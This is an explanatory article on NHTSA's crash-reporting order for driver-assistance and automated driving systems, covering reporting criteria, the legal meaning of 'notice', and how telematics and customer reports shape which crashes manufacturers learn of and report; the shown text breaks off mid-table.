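# How crash reports on automated driving depend on what manufacturers learn

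## The federal crash-reporting order

Standing General Order 2021-01 (the General Order) requires named companies to report certain crashes in the United States that involve driver assistance or automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, issued it in June 2021 and has amended it three times since. NHTSA publishes the reports in data files that it updates monthly. A company must report a crash only after receiving notice of it. Companies differ greatly in how, and whether, they learn of crashes, so two companies whose cars crash equally often can file very different numbers of reports.

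### Level 2 systems and automated driving systems

The General Order takes its categories from SAE, an engineering society whose scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and the order does not require reports of crashes involving one. A Level 2 system does both at once, but the human driver must keep supervising. An automated driving system (ADS) is a Level 3, 4 or 5 system, which performs the whole driving task under at least some conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready as long as the vehicle stays within the conditions its designers set. Level 5 has no such limits.

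Tesla's driver assistance is an example of a Level 2 system. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, from late 2024, reports that Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies. Waymo, an Alphabet company, uses an ADS in its robotaxis. Stillman's July 2026 Bloomberg report, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, calls Waymo the leading US operator of paid robotaxi rides.

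Most Level 2 systems are privately owned because carmakers sell them as a feature of ordinary cars. Millions of vehicles already have them, and they are increasingly available as standard or optional equipment, according to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The buyer supervises the system, so the carmaker does not need to stay involved after the car is sold.

ADS technology is still in development and works only within limits, and the companies developing it mostly operate the vehicles themselves. The original version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) describes many of these vehicles as being tested in company fleets, in particular communities and for a limited purpose such as taxi or delivery service. Federal law also encourages some companies to keep their vehicles. One exception lets certain established carmakers use public roads to test vehicles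 that do not meet federal safety standards, on condition that they never sell them.

The type of technology does not always indicate who owns the car. Carmakers test their own Level 2 prototypes, and the definition of an ADS allows for private ownership. A prototype of a system meant to become an ADS counts as an ADS even with a safety operator on board. Companies have sometimes reported Level 2 systems as ADS and the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the entries. The distinction matters because ADS crashes are reportable on wider grounds.

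### Which crashes a company must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current terms. The agency issued it on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June 2025. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it. There were 106 of these in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). They include carmakers such as Ford and Honda, as well as the parts supplier Bosch, the chip company NVIDIA, the driverless-truck developer Kodiak and the bus operator MV Transportation. Private drivers, independent dealers and government bodies have no duty under the order. Where two named companies share responsibility for a vehicle, such as the carmaker and the developer of its software, one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information.

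The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The vehicle with the automation can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its braking or steering contributes, or allegedly contributes, to a collision between two other vehicles. The order covers only crashes on publicly accessible roads in the United States or its territories.

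Under the order, the system counts as engaged if it was in use, or if someone tried to switch it on, even unsuccessfully, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A crash therefore still counts if the driver took back control ten seconds before hitting a barrier. NHTSA justifies the 30 seconds as an allowance for the handover between the system and the driver, and for drivers' confusion about which of them is in control.

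Engagement alone does not make a crash reportable. For a Level 2 system the crash must also have led to one of four outcomes:

- a death
- someone's transport to a hospital for medical treatment
- a collision with a vulnerable road user, which means anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels (pedestrians and cyclists, but motorcyclists too)
- the deployment of an air bag

For an ADS, a vehicle that needs towing away is a fifth trigger for a report. The air bag that fired or the person who was hurt can be in the other car. The company has five calendar days from receiving notice to file its report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked in 2026 for five business days instead, and NHTSA refused.

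Less serious crashes are reportable only if an ADS was engaged, and the company must report them by the 15th of the month after it receives notice. Such a crash qualifies if the company can reasonably expect the damage to exceed $1,000. Below that sum, it still qualifies if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. As NHTSA intended, this mainly excludes minor crashes in which someone else hits a stationary robotaxi.

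| What the crash led to | Level 2 system engaged | ADS engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Within five days | Within five days |
| Transport of anyone to a hospital for treatment | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | Within five days | Within five days |
| Tow-away of any vehicle, none of the above | Not reportable | Within five days |
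| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Not reportable | Monthly |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less; subject vehicle alone, or it struck something | Not reportable | Monthly |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less; another vehicle struck the subject vehicle | Not reportable | Not reportable |

("Subject vehicle" is the order's term for the vehicle with the automation.)

The company files what it has by the deadline, so the first report may be incomplete. If it later receives notice of materially new information about a crash subject to the five-day deadline, such as a more serious injury or a different engagement status, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month.

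NHTSA expects 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 crashes from about 43 companies, and about 5,425 on ADS crashes from about 67, even though ADS is the rarer technology. The wider criteria for ADS explain much of the difference, since 2,615 of the ADS reports are monthly ones. But the forecast for five-day ADS reports alone is 2,810, which is still not far below the Level 2 figure, although Level 2 systems are on millions of cars. This is a reason to ask how each company finds out about its crashes. It doesn't prove that Level 2 crashes are going unreported, because a robotaxi spends most of its working day with the system engaged, and its reporting criteria include tow-aways. NHTSA also expects the Level 2 reports to be very unevenly spread, with some companies filing many more than the average of 86.

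A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The maximum for a related series of violations is $139,356,994. If each unreported crash is one violation, a company with 50 unreported crashes would reach that maximum in about 100 days. NHTSA can also refer the matter to the Department of Justice, which can sue to compel a response.

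### Earlier versions and present status

The original order of 29 June 2021 gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced it on 12 August 2021. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the amendment made no substantive changes. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), dated 5 April 2023, took effect that May and remained in effect until the current version replaced it.

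In late 2024, Engadget, citing Reuters, reported that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the order because it considered the data collection excessive. NHTSA instead trimmed the order in a third amendment. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), the amendment ended one-day reports and monthly filings from companies with nothing to report, greatly reduced duplicate reports of the same crash, and limited reporting of minor ADS crashes, all of which had been reportable, to those that meet a damage threshold. It also removed tow-aways as a ground for reporting Level 2 crashes, which affects any comparison of reports from before and after the amendment. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available through weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days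 later, and most companies telephoned or wrote about especially noteworthy crashes anyway.

The third amendment runs for three years from its issue, until April 2028. NHTSA can still penalise failures to report under the earlier versions.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it collects information like these crash reports from the public. OMB last approved the reports on 6 March 2023, for three years. In early March 2026 NHTSA gave notice that it would seek an extension of a current approval. By late May it was seeking the reinstatement of a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed, though the word "extension" still appears in the supporting statement filed with the request. A lapse could matter because the Act excuses people from answering a federal collection of information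 that does not display a valid OMB control number. A company facing a penalty over a crash during the lapse might well use this as a defence. It is hard to say whether that defence would work against an order that NHTSA issued under a separate safety statute, and it is unclear whether OMB has since granted the request.

NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation (Regulation Identifier Number 2127-AM63), which would make the reporting duty permanent. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, a law-firm note of September 2025, forecast a proposal that November, but the timetable has slipped, and in May 2026 the agency still described the rulemaking as planned. The law firm Sidley describes the plan as largely a codification of the existing order, perhaps with a wider scope. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire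 And Recall Initiatives*, dated 19 November 2026, covers a proposed lighting standard for automated vehicles and a planned committee on tire safety but does not mention a crash-reporting rule. A single overview is weak evidence that no rule has been proposed, but as of December 2026 the third amendment appears to be in force.

### What the order is for

NHTSA collects the reports to find defects. US law forbids carmakers to sell vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and requires a recall when such a defect is found. To enforce this law, the agency has to learn of suspicious crashes while the evidence is fresh. Its older scheme, early warning reporting, was poorly suited to this. NHTSA explains that companies file those reports only quarterly, that a death appears in them only if a third party has made a claim or alleged a defect, and that they do not identify which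 vehicles had a Level 2 system or an ADS. A company that operates automated vehicles but does not make them need not file at all.

NHTSA staff screen each report filed under the General Order, usually in about 15 minutes, and decide whether to follow up by inspecting the vehicle or crash site, issuing a compulsory request for information, or opening a formal defect investigation. NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations.

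In the May 2026 notice, NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it is not currently designed to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. In the same passage, it declines to add fleet mileage to the reports. This description fits the agency's needs, because a handful of similar crashes can be enough to open an investigation, even if many others go unreported. But finding out whether one company's cars crash more often than another's requires a count that misses the same share of crashes at both companies, and the order does not ensure that.

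The five-day and monthly deadlines both run from when the company receives notice of a crash, not from the crash itself. Notice means information about the crash from any source, verified or not. If the company never receives any, no report is due, however bad the crash was. A crash therefore enters the data only if it is reportable and the company has notice of it.

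## When a company counts as knowing of a crash

Under NHTSA's definition, a company can have notice of a crash that never happened. If a stranger phones a carmaker and claims that its Level 2 system steered his car into a tree and the air bag deployed, the carmaker has notice even if he is lying. A company can also lack notice of a fatal crash that its own engineers could have found quickly if asked to look.

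### What the definition covers

In the current order, NHTSA defines notice as "information you have received from any internal or external source and in any form" about an incident that happened or allegedly happened. "You" means the company named in the order, not a particular employee or department. Because the information must be "received", facts in a police file or data stored in a wrecked car are not notice until they reach the company.

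Almost everything else in the definition broadens it. An internal source could be a test driver or an engineer, and an external source could be a customer, a newspaper or a federal investigator. A phone call counts as much as a letter. NHTSA's examples are vehicle reports, test reports, crash reports, media reports, consumer reports, claims, demands and lawsuits, and the list is open-ended.

A company has notice of a crash, or of an outcome such as a death or an air bag deployment, once it has "facts or alleged facts" that would meet the order's criteria, even if it hasn't verified them or they turn out to be false. This wording has been in the order since its first version, which Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues standing general order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) quotes.

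The one exception is that a company does not have notice of a crash it learns of solely from a report another company filed under the General Order, unless it has materially additional or different information. If it later learns of the crash in some other way, its deadline runs from that later date.

NHTSA describes this definition as broader than the one in 49 CFR 579.4, which defines terms for the early warning rules. Under 579.4, a notice is a document that a manufacturer receives from someone other than NHTSA and that doesn't demand relief. Media articles don't count, and the rules treat a written demand separately, as a "claim". Suppose a woman phones a carmaker to say that her brother died in one of its cars with the Level 2 system on, and that he had probably fallen asleep. Her call is notice under the General Order, but it would not lead to an early warning report of a death, because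 she sent no document, made no demand and alleged no defect.

### Verified knowledge and constructive knowledge

Carmakers and technology firms objected in 2021 that unverified facts would make the reports less useful and more burdensome. NHTSA answered that it needed to hear allegations before a company spent "some indeterminate amount of time" checking them. A company that disputes an allegation, or hasn't had time to look into it, can say so in the narrative section of the report. The agency accepted a suggestion from the Self-Driving Coalition, an industry group, to change the form's heading "Highest Injury Severity" to "Highest Injury Severity Alleged". In 2026, some commenters asked for independent verification of reports, but NHTSA refused because checking would delay them.

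Notice therefore requires less than verified knowledge, but the company must actually have received the information. Constructive knowledge has no such requirement, because the law treats a company as knowing whatever reasonable care would have revealed. Some other safety statutes use that standard, but NHTSA wrote in a footnote to its December 2021 reply that nothing in the General Order requires a company "to affirmatively seek out facts" of which it has no notice.

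The same footnote includes an expectation that companies will investigate safety incidents "with reasonable diligence" as part of their ordinary search for defects. This expectation relates to the duty to report safety defects, which is separate from the duty to report crashes. A manufacturer must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of when it identified the defect, or should have identified it with reasonable diligence. NHTSA relies for the "should have identified" standard on *United States v. General Motors*, a 1987 federal court decision that an appeals court upheld on other grounds.

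A carmaker can be late in reporting a defect without being late in reporting the crashes that involve it. Suppose that twenty crashes share a steering fault and the carmaker has heard of two of them. If a diligent inquiry into those two would have exposed the fault, the carmaker may already be late in telling NHTSA about the defect, but it is not late in reporting the eighteen crashes it has not heard of.

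### Notice that the system was engaged

The order's definition of notice does not mention whether the system was engaged. The passage on unverified facts covers only the crash itself and its serious outcomes. Engagement is a separate requirement for a report, set elsewhere in the order, and it is met if the system was engaged, whether or not anyone has told the company so.

This wording can be read strictly, so that the five days would start once the company had notice of a crash and of a serious outcome. If the system had in fact been engaged, a report would be due regardless of what the company had heard about whether it was. Carmakers would therefore have to check whether the system was engaged in every serious crash they learned of.

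NHTSA has read the order differently. Parts suppliers feared that they would have to search for crashes of any car containing one of their components. NHTSA replied in December 2021 that a company must report a consumer vehicle's crash only if it receives information satisfying each of three criteria: a vehicle with its equipment crashed, the system was engaged within the 30-second window, and the crash had one of the serious outcomes. A supplier that learns of a crash need not investigate whether the remaining criteria are met. This explicit release from investigating is addressed to suppliers, but NHTSA added that "every other reporting entity" must also have notice of every criterion before it has to report, and its footnote about not seeking out facts covers all companies.

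This guidance comes from a paperwork notice about an earlier version of the order, and NHTSA did not add it to later versions. Still, the definition's wording on this point has barely changed since, and the agency would struggle to penalise a company that had followed its published explanation.

A mere allegation that the system was on is probably enough to count as notice of engagement. The passage on unverified facts does not cover engagement, but in the same reply NHTSA described information from any source, "verified or unverified", as notice of whatever facts it contains. The current order also supports this reading. It requires companies to update a report when the engagement status changes, which they would rarely need to do if they reported only after establishing whether the system was on.

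Whether a crash must be reported can therefore depend on what the driver says. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021) asked NHTSA about a customer who calls the carmaker after a crash in which the air bag fired, but who does not know or remember whether the Level 2 system was on. Under NHTSA's explanation, no report is due after that call, and the General Order does not oblige the carmaker to retrieve the car's data to find out. If the customer says "I think it was on", a report is due within five days.

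A smaller mismatch concerns injuries. The order's definition of notice refers to a "hospital-treated injury", whereas its reporting condition is that someone was transported to a hospital for treatment. In 2021 the Alliance asked about an occupant who goes to hospital on their own some time after the crash, and proposed counting only transport from the scene. The order still contains both phrases. The reporting condition does not require the journey to start at the scene, so a cautious company would report a crash in which an occupant went to hospital later.

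### Four difficult cases

A car may send its manufacturer a message that an air bag has fired and that the Level 2 system was on, and the message may sit unread on a server. The company has still received information in electronic form from a vehicle, and nothing in the definition of notice requires anyone to have read it. The better view is that the five days start when the message arrives. In 2021 the Alliance proposed that a company should count as having received notice only when a responsible person or department "is made aware of a potential incident", and NHTSA declined to limit the definition to particular people. But that argument was about which employees count, not unread data, so it doesn't quite settle the matter. When a company finds old records on its own systems, the start date determines how late its report is, which matters for late reports such as Tesla's.

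The case is harder if the air bag message is on one server and the record of when the system was on is on another. The company has received both facts, and "you" means the whole company, which favours finding that it has notice. A carmaker could reply that matching the two records is an investigation, and that NHTSA has disclaimed any duty to investigate. That argument is weaker here than in the case of the forgetful driver, because the company doesn't need to look outside its own files. But if the record of when the system was on never left the car, the company has not received it.

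Suppose an independent dealer has a repair file with photographs of the damage and a note that the owner blames the driver assistance. The dealer is a separate business with no duty under the order, and the manufacturer has not received the information in its file. The manufacturer does receive whatever the dealer passes on, for example in a warranty claim or a call to the manufacturer's technical staff. An order for replacement air bags alone suggests that the air bags deployed, but doesn't show where the car crashed or whether a Level 2 system was engaged. If the manufacturer can open the dealer's files remotely but hasn't, it is unclear whether it has "received" the information, which is the word used in the order.

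*A news story that names the make of the car.* A local station reports that a car of a certain make hit and killed a pedestrian. Once someone at the carmaker sees the story, the company has notice of a crash and of two of the serious outcomes. It does not have notice that a Level 2 system was engaged, and without the model and model year it may not know whether the car had one. This story alone does not require a report. If the story adds that, according to the police, the driver had the system switched on, the company has all the notice it needs and must report. The same applies if the company can match the plain story to data already on its servers, subject to the doubt about matching records. If nobody at the company sees the story, the company has no notice. NHTSA understands that many companies already monitor the news for crashes of their vehicles, but the order does not require them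 to.

A driver's claim that the system was on, when no log exists, is the easiest of the four cases. The driver has alleged engagement, so a report is due if the crash was serious enough, and the company can note in the narrative that it has no data. The case is harder when a log contradicts the driver. NHTSA wrote in 2021 that it needs to hear allegations "regardless of whether they are disputed", which suggests that the company should file a report and explain the contradiction. The Alliance argued for replacing the original one-day deadline with five days partly because the extra time would let companies rule out crashes that did not meet the criteria and never report them. Companies now have the five days, but nothing in NHTSA's explanation allows them to use the time to discard a driver's allegation that they believe they have disproved. A company that was sure of its log might well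 risk not reporting the crash.

### The dispute over the definition

The Alliance sent NHTSA 37 questions about the order on 6 July 2021, a week after the agency issued it, and sent them again in November with its own proposed answers. Several were about notice. The Alliance asked who in the company has to hear of a crash, whether a social media post counts if nobody sent it to the company, and when the reporting period starts if the post appears on a public holiday.

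The Alliance wanted NHTSA to draw on the early warning rules, particularly their definition of a consumer complaint. It thought that a workable definition of notice would specify who submits the information, what the information is and who in the company it is addressed to, and that the General Order specified only what the information is. Notice would then cover information that someone had deliberately sent to the manufacturer and that had reached the people who normally handle it, such as customer relations staff, lawyers or executives. Other industry bodies, including the US Chamber of Commerce, also thought the General Order's definition was too broad, as did the driverless-vehicle developer Aurora.

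The main objection was practical. A large carmaker has thousands of employees, and the Alliance asked whether the company has received notice if a production-line worker reads about a crash on a phone at lunch. If so, the company would need an entirely new system to collect such information from its workers.

NHTSA rejected every proposed limit. It had found media reports a valuable first source of information on crashes and saw no reason to restrict notice to written claims. It said that nobody had offered a real example of a production-line worker's knowledge triggering a report, and that it knew of no report filed for that reason. It declined to decide whether a company is considered to know what a janitor or a marketing intern knows. It expected each company to set up internal processes and training suited to its size, and promised to consider "any appropriate enforcement discretion"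 in a case about an employee far removed from safety work. A company may therefore have notice of a crash that a production-line worker reads about at lunch, but NHTSA probably would not take enforcement action over it. Companies can work with this outcome, although it leaves them with some legal uncertainty.

The Alliance's second argument has held up better. It wrote that companies could not be expected to interpret so broad a definition of notice consistently, so NHTSA should publish no crash reports until it had fixed the problem. This argument has some merit, because the agency let each company design its own way of collecting information. But the Alliance's proposed fix would not have produced comparable figures either. If only messages addressed to the right department counted, a carmaker's total would depend even more on whether its customers wrote to it. It is also unclear whether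 an automatic signal from a car would have qualified as information that someone "affirmatively sent".

The 2023 amendment made one concession to the companies, an exception for crashes they knew of only from another company's report. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023), a law-firm note, presents the exception as a clarification. It was useful because the August 2021 version had no such exception and NHTSA publishes the reports. On a literal reading of that version, a supplier that came across a carmaker's report in the public data would have received information from an external source and might have had to file its own report.

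However, the General Order's exception covers only reports filed under the order itself. The Alliance had also objected to having to report crashes described in owners' complaints to NHTSA, which carmakers can read. It thought it pointless for companies to send the agency back its own information. Early warning reporting avoids this problem because, under 579.4, a notice has to come from someone other than NHTSA. Under the order, though, a carmaker appears to have notice if it reads a complaint in NHTSA's database that describes a crash, a serious outcome and an engaged system.

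The argument resumed in 2026, when NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the collection of reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) focused on the work the definition creates. Between 2018 and 2022, carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year about crashes under the early warning rules. Not all of them concerned cars with driver assistance, but a company has to read each one to see whether the crash is reportable. Because first accounts are often ambiguous, it may also have to keep monitoring a case in which nobody has yet mentioned a Level 2 system. The Alliance expects the number of claims and notices to review to grow, since by model year 2025 roughly half of new vehicles were available with a system that combines steering assistance and adaptive cruise control. It wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order altogether.

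Eighteen thousand documents a year is about 50 a day across the industry, which does not sound like a heavy burden, though the General Order adds phone calls, news stories and vehicle data to the total. The Alliance's complaint highlights that a company must examine whatever information it receives, even though it has no duty to look for crashes.

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports made the opposite criticism of the definition in *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension 5-4-2026* (2026). It called the reliance on notice "a significant weakness" because a manufacturer that does not collect crash data from its vehicles can claim to have nothing to report. Its example was Ford, whose BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. According to Consumer Reports, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that Ford ran telematics programmes to evaluate its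 system but had not designed them to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to "clarify" that a manufacturer with the technical capability to receive data from its vehicles, or to monitor their performance, has a duty to identify crashes and report them. This would be much more than a clarification, because the duty would depend on what a company could find out instead of what it has received. That is close to constructive knowledge and contrary to NHTSA's 2021 statement that companies need not seek out facts. NHTSA would also have to decide how much capability is enough, since a car that can send its maker a battery reading may not be able to send a usable record of a crash.

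NHTSA replied to both organisations in May 2026 and kept the definition unchanged. It pointed out that notice includes information from "any" source and in "any" form and "is not limited to information received only from telematics". A carmaker therefore cannot ignore a lawsuit or a news story on the grounds that its cars sent no signal. But the reply does not answer Consumer Reports' objection, which was about companies that receive no information until someone else tells them. NHTSA also checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to make sure that companies are reporting the crashes they should. If it finds an unreported crash that way, it can ask the company about it, and the question may itself give the company notice. A company that had no earlier notice has broken no rule by not reporting the crash before then.

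## How news of a crash reaches the manufacturer

A carmaker can learn of a crash from the car, from someone who was in the crash or heard about it, or from its own staff if it operates the vehicle. Companies have to tell NHTSA how they first learned of the crash. On the December 2021 version of the agency's *Incident Report Form*, they could choose a complaint or claim, telematics (data the vehicle transmits to the company), a field report from an employee or representative, a law enforcement agency, testing, the media, or "other".

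By mid-May 2022, less than a year after reporting began, 12 companies had reported 392 crashes of cars with Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on these cars lists telematics and complaints or claims as the most common sources of crash information, and the two miss different crashes.

### The signal from the car

A telematics report starts with a trigger, an event that the car's software treats as a crash. The car also needs a record of whether the Level 2 system was on in the preceding 30 seconds. Its modem needs power, a working antenna and a cellular network within range to send both facts. The company's server then has to receive the message, and a person or a program has to check it against the General Order's criteria. If any step before the check fails, the company may hear nothing. If the check itself fails, the company already has the information, and the fault lies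 in its own data processing.

NHTSA examined how Tesla learns of crashes as part of EA22002, its investigation into whether Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, kept drivers attentive enough. The investigation covered about two million cars and closed in April 2024, after Tesla issued a recall. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla is not aware of every crash involving Autopilot, or even every severe one. Its cars can send crash data only where they have a cellular connection, and only if the crash hasn't damaged the antenna.

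Another limit is that Tesla largely receives data only for crashes in which restraints deploy, which NHTSA calls pyrotechnic deployment. The term covers air bags, seat-belt pretensioners and a device in the hood that reduces injuries to pedestrians.

NHTSA's investigators found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through telematics. The agency doesn't say how many, and Tesla may have learned of some another way, such as from the driver. Still, the finding shows that a carmaker can't rely only on the data its cars send automatically to learn of every crash.

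A violent crash is more likely to fire an air bag, which triggers a message to the manufacturer, but it is also more likely to break the antenna or cut the power needed to send that message. Manufacturers may therefore not learn of some of the worst crashes, as well as the mild ones, though NHTSA gives no figure for how often this happens.

Even when a signal arrives, it can leave out much of the important information. NHTSA warns that a company may quickly learn from the car that an air bag fired without learning whether anyone was hurt. The early Level 2 reports show the same gap, with companies giving an injury severity for only 98 of the 392 crashes. In EA22002, NHTSA found 510 Tesla crashes through General Order reports between August 2022 and August 2023, but it relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and obtained video and data logs for only some of them.

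### A connected car that did not report its crash

On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. The car was connected and enrolled in two of Ford's telematics programmes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes both programmes in detail.

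The first programme records a broad set of data once a second on roads Ford has approved for hands-free driving, and periodically sends it to Ford's servers over cellular or Wi-Fi. Its data for the San Antonio trip stop about five and a half minutes before the crash, perhaps because the car never sent the last batch. The second programme covers a limited number of randomly selected cars and sends a few variables whenever the driver-monitoring system changes state, for example when it warns the driver to look at the road. It recorded two such warnings during hands-free driving, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and its last sample came six seconds before impact.

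The second programme's data were therefore enough to show that BlueCruise was on within the General Order's 30-second window. But neither programme transmits direct signs of a crash, such as an air bag deployment, so Ford could have known that the system was on without knowing that the car had crashed. After a typical customer complaint, by contrast, the company knows of the crash but may not know whether the system was on.

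Ford told WardsAuto that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford had never designed the telematics programmes to send a crash signal, so the missing signal was not a malfunction either. The NTSB concluded that this design restricts Ford's ability to identify relevant crashes and comply with the General Order.

The Mach-E also had an automatic emergency-call feature, 911 Assist. Ford ships the car with the feature turned off, and the driver has to enable it and pair a phone. The NTSB could not determine whether this driver had done so, but none of the emergency calls the police received came from the system. Even a successful call would have given the car's location and basic details to local dispatchers, not to Ford.

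Other carmakers handle emergency calls differently. GM's OnStar has connected crashed cars to an adviser since the 1990s, which brings news of the crash much closer to the manufacturer. But as NHTSA explained in 2021, the company must also have notice that the Level 2 system was on. An emergency call that gives only a location and reports that an air bag deployed doesn't provide that notice, unless the company can match the call with data it already has.

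An owner's choices can also keep crash data from reaching the manufacturer. Ford requires drivers to agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but owners can later opt out and keep using it. Their cars can then crash with BlueCruise engaged without sending Ford any data. If a subscription that covers only the data connection lapses, the Level 2 system may keep working after the car stops sending data. If the subscription was for the Level 2 system itself, the system stops working and can't be engaged in a crash.

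### What a restraint-deployment trigger misses

Most crashes do not set off an air bag. In EA22002, NHTSA looked at 2021 data from its count of fatal crashes and its sample of police-reported crashes, and found that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes included an air bag deployment.

The 18 percent is a share of all police-reported crashes, whatever the make of car and whether or not it had driver assistance. It is not Tesla's capture rate, meaning the share of its reportable crashes that Tesla learns of and reports. Many of the police-reported crashes were too mild to fall under the General Order. Because air bag deployment is one of the order's criteria, a trigger based on it will catch a much larger share of reportable crashes than of crashes in general.

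Suppose police record 1,000 crashes of cars with a Level 2 system engaged. An air bag fires in 180 of them. In another 70, no air bag fires but someone goes to hospital or a car hits a pedestrian, which brings the number of reportable crashes to 250. If every deployment produced a signal and every signal got through, the company would learn of 180 out of 250, or 72 percent. The 70 is an invented number, and the 72 percent depends heavily on it.

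Lost signals lower the real capture rate, as do crashes in which only the other car's air bag fires. Customer reports and news stories raise it, and so can seat-belt pretensioners, if they fire in a reportable crash in which no air bag does. The rate also depends on the reporting criteria. When NHTSA published the 18 percent figure, a Level 2 crash was also reportable if any vehicle needed towing, and many cars need towing after crashes in which no air bag fires. NHTSA dropped that criterion in June 2025, so a deployment trigger now covers a larger share of reportable crashes, even if Tesla's telematics has not changed.

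The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wrote in 2026 that air bag deployment is the criterion that reported crashes most often meet under the current order. This may reflect how companies find crashes as much as what happens in them. If a company's cars send a signal mainly when an air bag deploys, most of the crashes it reports will involve air bag deployment.

The clearest gap is a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Air bag systems respond to a sudden change in the car's motion, and a person is too light to change it much. If a car weighing two tonnes hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 mph and carries him along, it loses 75/2,075 of its speed, or about 1.4 mph. The Ford in San Antonio, by contrast, lost 34 mph in about a fifth of a second. A pedestrian can therefore die without any air bag firing. Tesla's trigger includes the device in the hood, so Tesla should learn of some of these crashes,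 but only when the car has the device and it fires.

A second gap arises when another vehicle hits a car from behind. The NTSB notes that the struck car's frontal air bags typically do not deploy in such collisions. If a Level 2 system brakes for no good reason and the car behind runs into it, someone in the front car may go to hospital with a neck injury even though none of that car's air bags deployed. The air bags of the car behind may well have deployed, which also makes the crash reportable. But any signal that car sends goes to its own manufacturer, which may have no connection with the system that braked.

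Some reportable crashes involve no contact with the automated car. If a car using a Level 2 system drifts out of its lane and two other cars collide while avoiding it, nothing triggers the drifting car's restraints, and its driver may not notice the collision.

### Data that stay in the car

A car that transmits nothing may still contain a good record of its crash. Its event data recorder, usually part of the module that controls the air bags, stores a few seconds of data such as speed, braking and steering. Unlike telematics, the recorder doesn't send data to the manufacturer, so someone has to get to the car and retrieve it. The San Antonio police did this when they removed the Ford's module and retrieved data from the last five seconds before impact.

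A recorder may also contain no data from a crash. In a second fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, the Ford hit a stopped Hyundai and pushed it into a stopped Toyota. The Toyota's recorder did not register the crash, probably because the car's ignition was off.

The event data recorder doesn't necessarily show whether a Level 2 system was on, either. A federal regulation, 49 CFR Part 563, governs what these recorders store, but no regulation requires carmakers to record the state of their driver assistance. Ford's cars store this information in other modules. Ford needed help from the system's supplier and a tool that is not commercially available to read the driver-monitoring module from the San Antonio crash. A separate BlueCruise module should have saved camera images and a record of whether the car had detected the Honda, but it saved nothing from the crash. Ford suggested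 that a sudden loss of electrical power was the reason. The corresponding module in the Philadelphia car did save its data.

Data from a car's event data recorder mostly helps a company or investigator who already knows of a crash. On its 2021 reporting form, NHTSA listed the recorder under the data available about a crash, but not among the sources of notice. Whoever sends the recorder's contents to the company will usually have already told it about the crash.

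### When someone has to tell the company

As of April 2024, most of the Level 2 manufacturers besides Tesla that NHTSA questioned during EA22002 learned of crashes mainly from customers. The customer files a claim after the crash, and the company then collects information or inspects the vehicle. NHTSA added, however, that telematics does not fully explain why these manufacturers' crash reports differ from Tesla's.

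A manufacturer can learn of a crash from the people affected only if one of them is able and willing to contact it. The driver may be dead or in hospital, and relatives may not know that the car had a Level 2 system. A driver who is unhurt will usually deal with the police and an insurer, neither of which needs the carmaker's help to handle an ordinary crash. Some drivers may not want to mention that they were relying on the system, while others may be keen to blame it. An injured pedestrian has a stronger reason to complain but usually can't tell whether the system was on.

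Ford's reports show how much depends on the driver. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents under the General Order's Level 2 rules. The NTSB sorted them by how Ford had learned of them:

| How Ford learned of the incident | July 2021 – May 2024 | June 2024 – December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The driver or the driver's representative | 7 | 9 |
| An owner's complaint to NHTSA | 1 | 1 |
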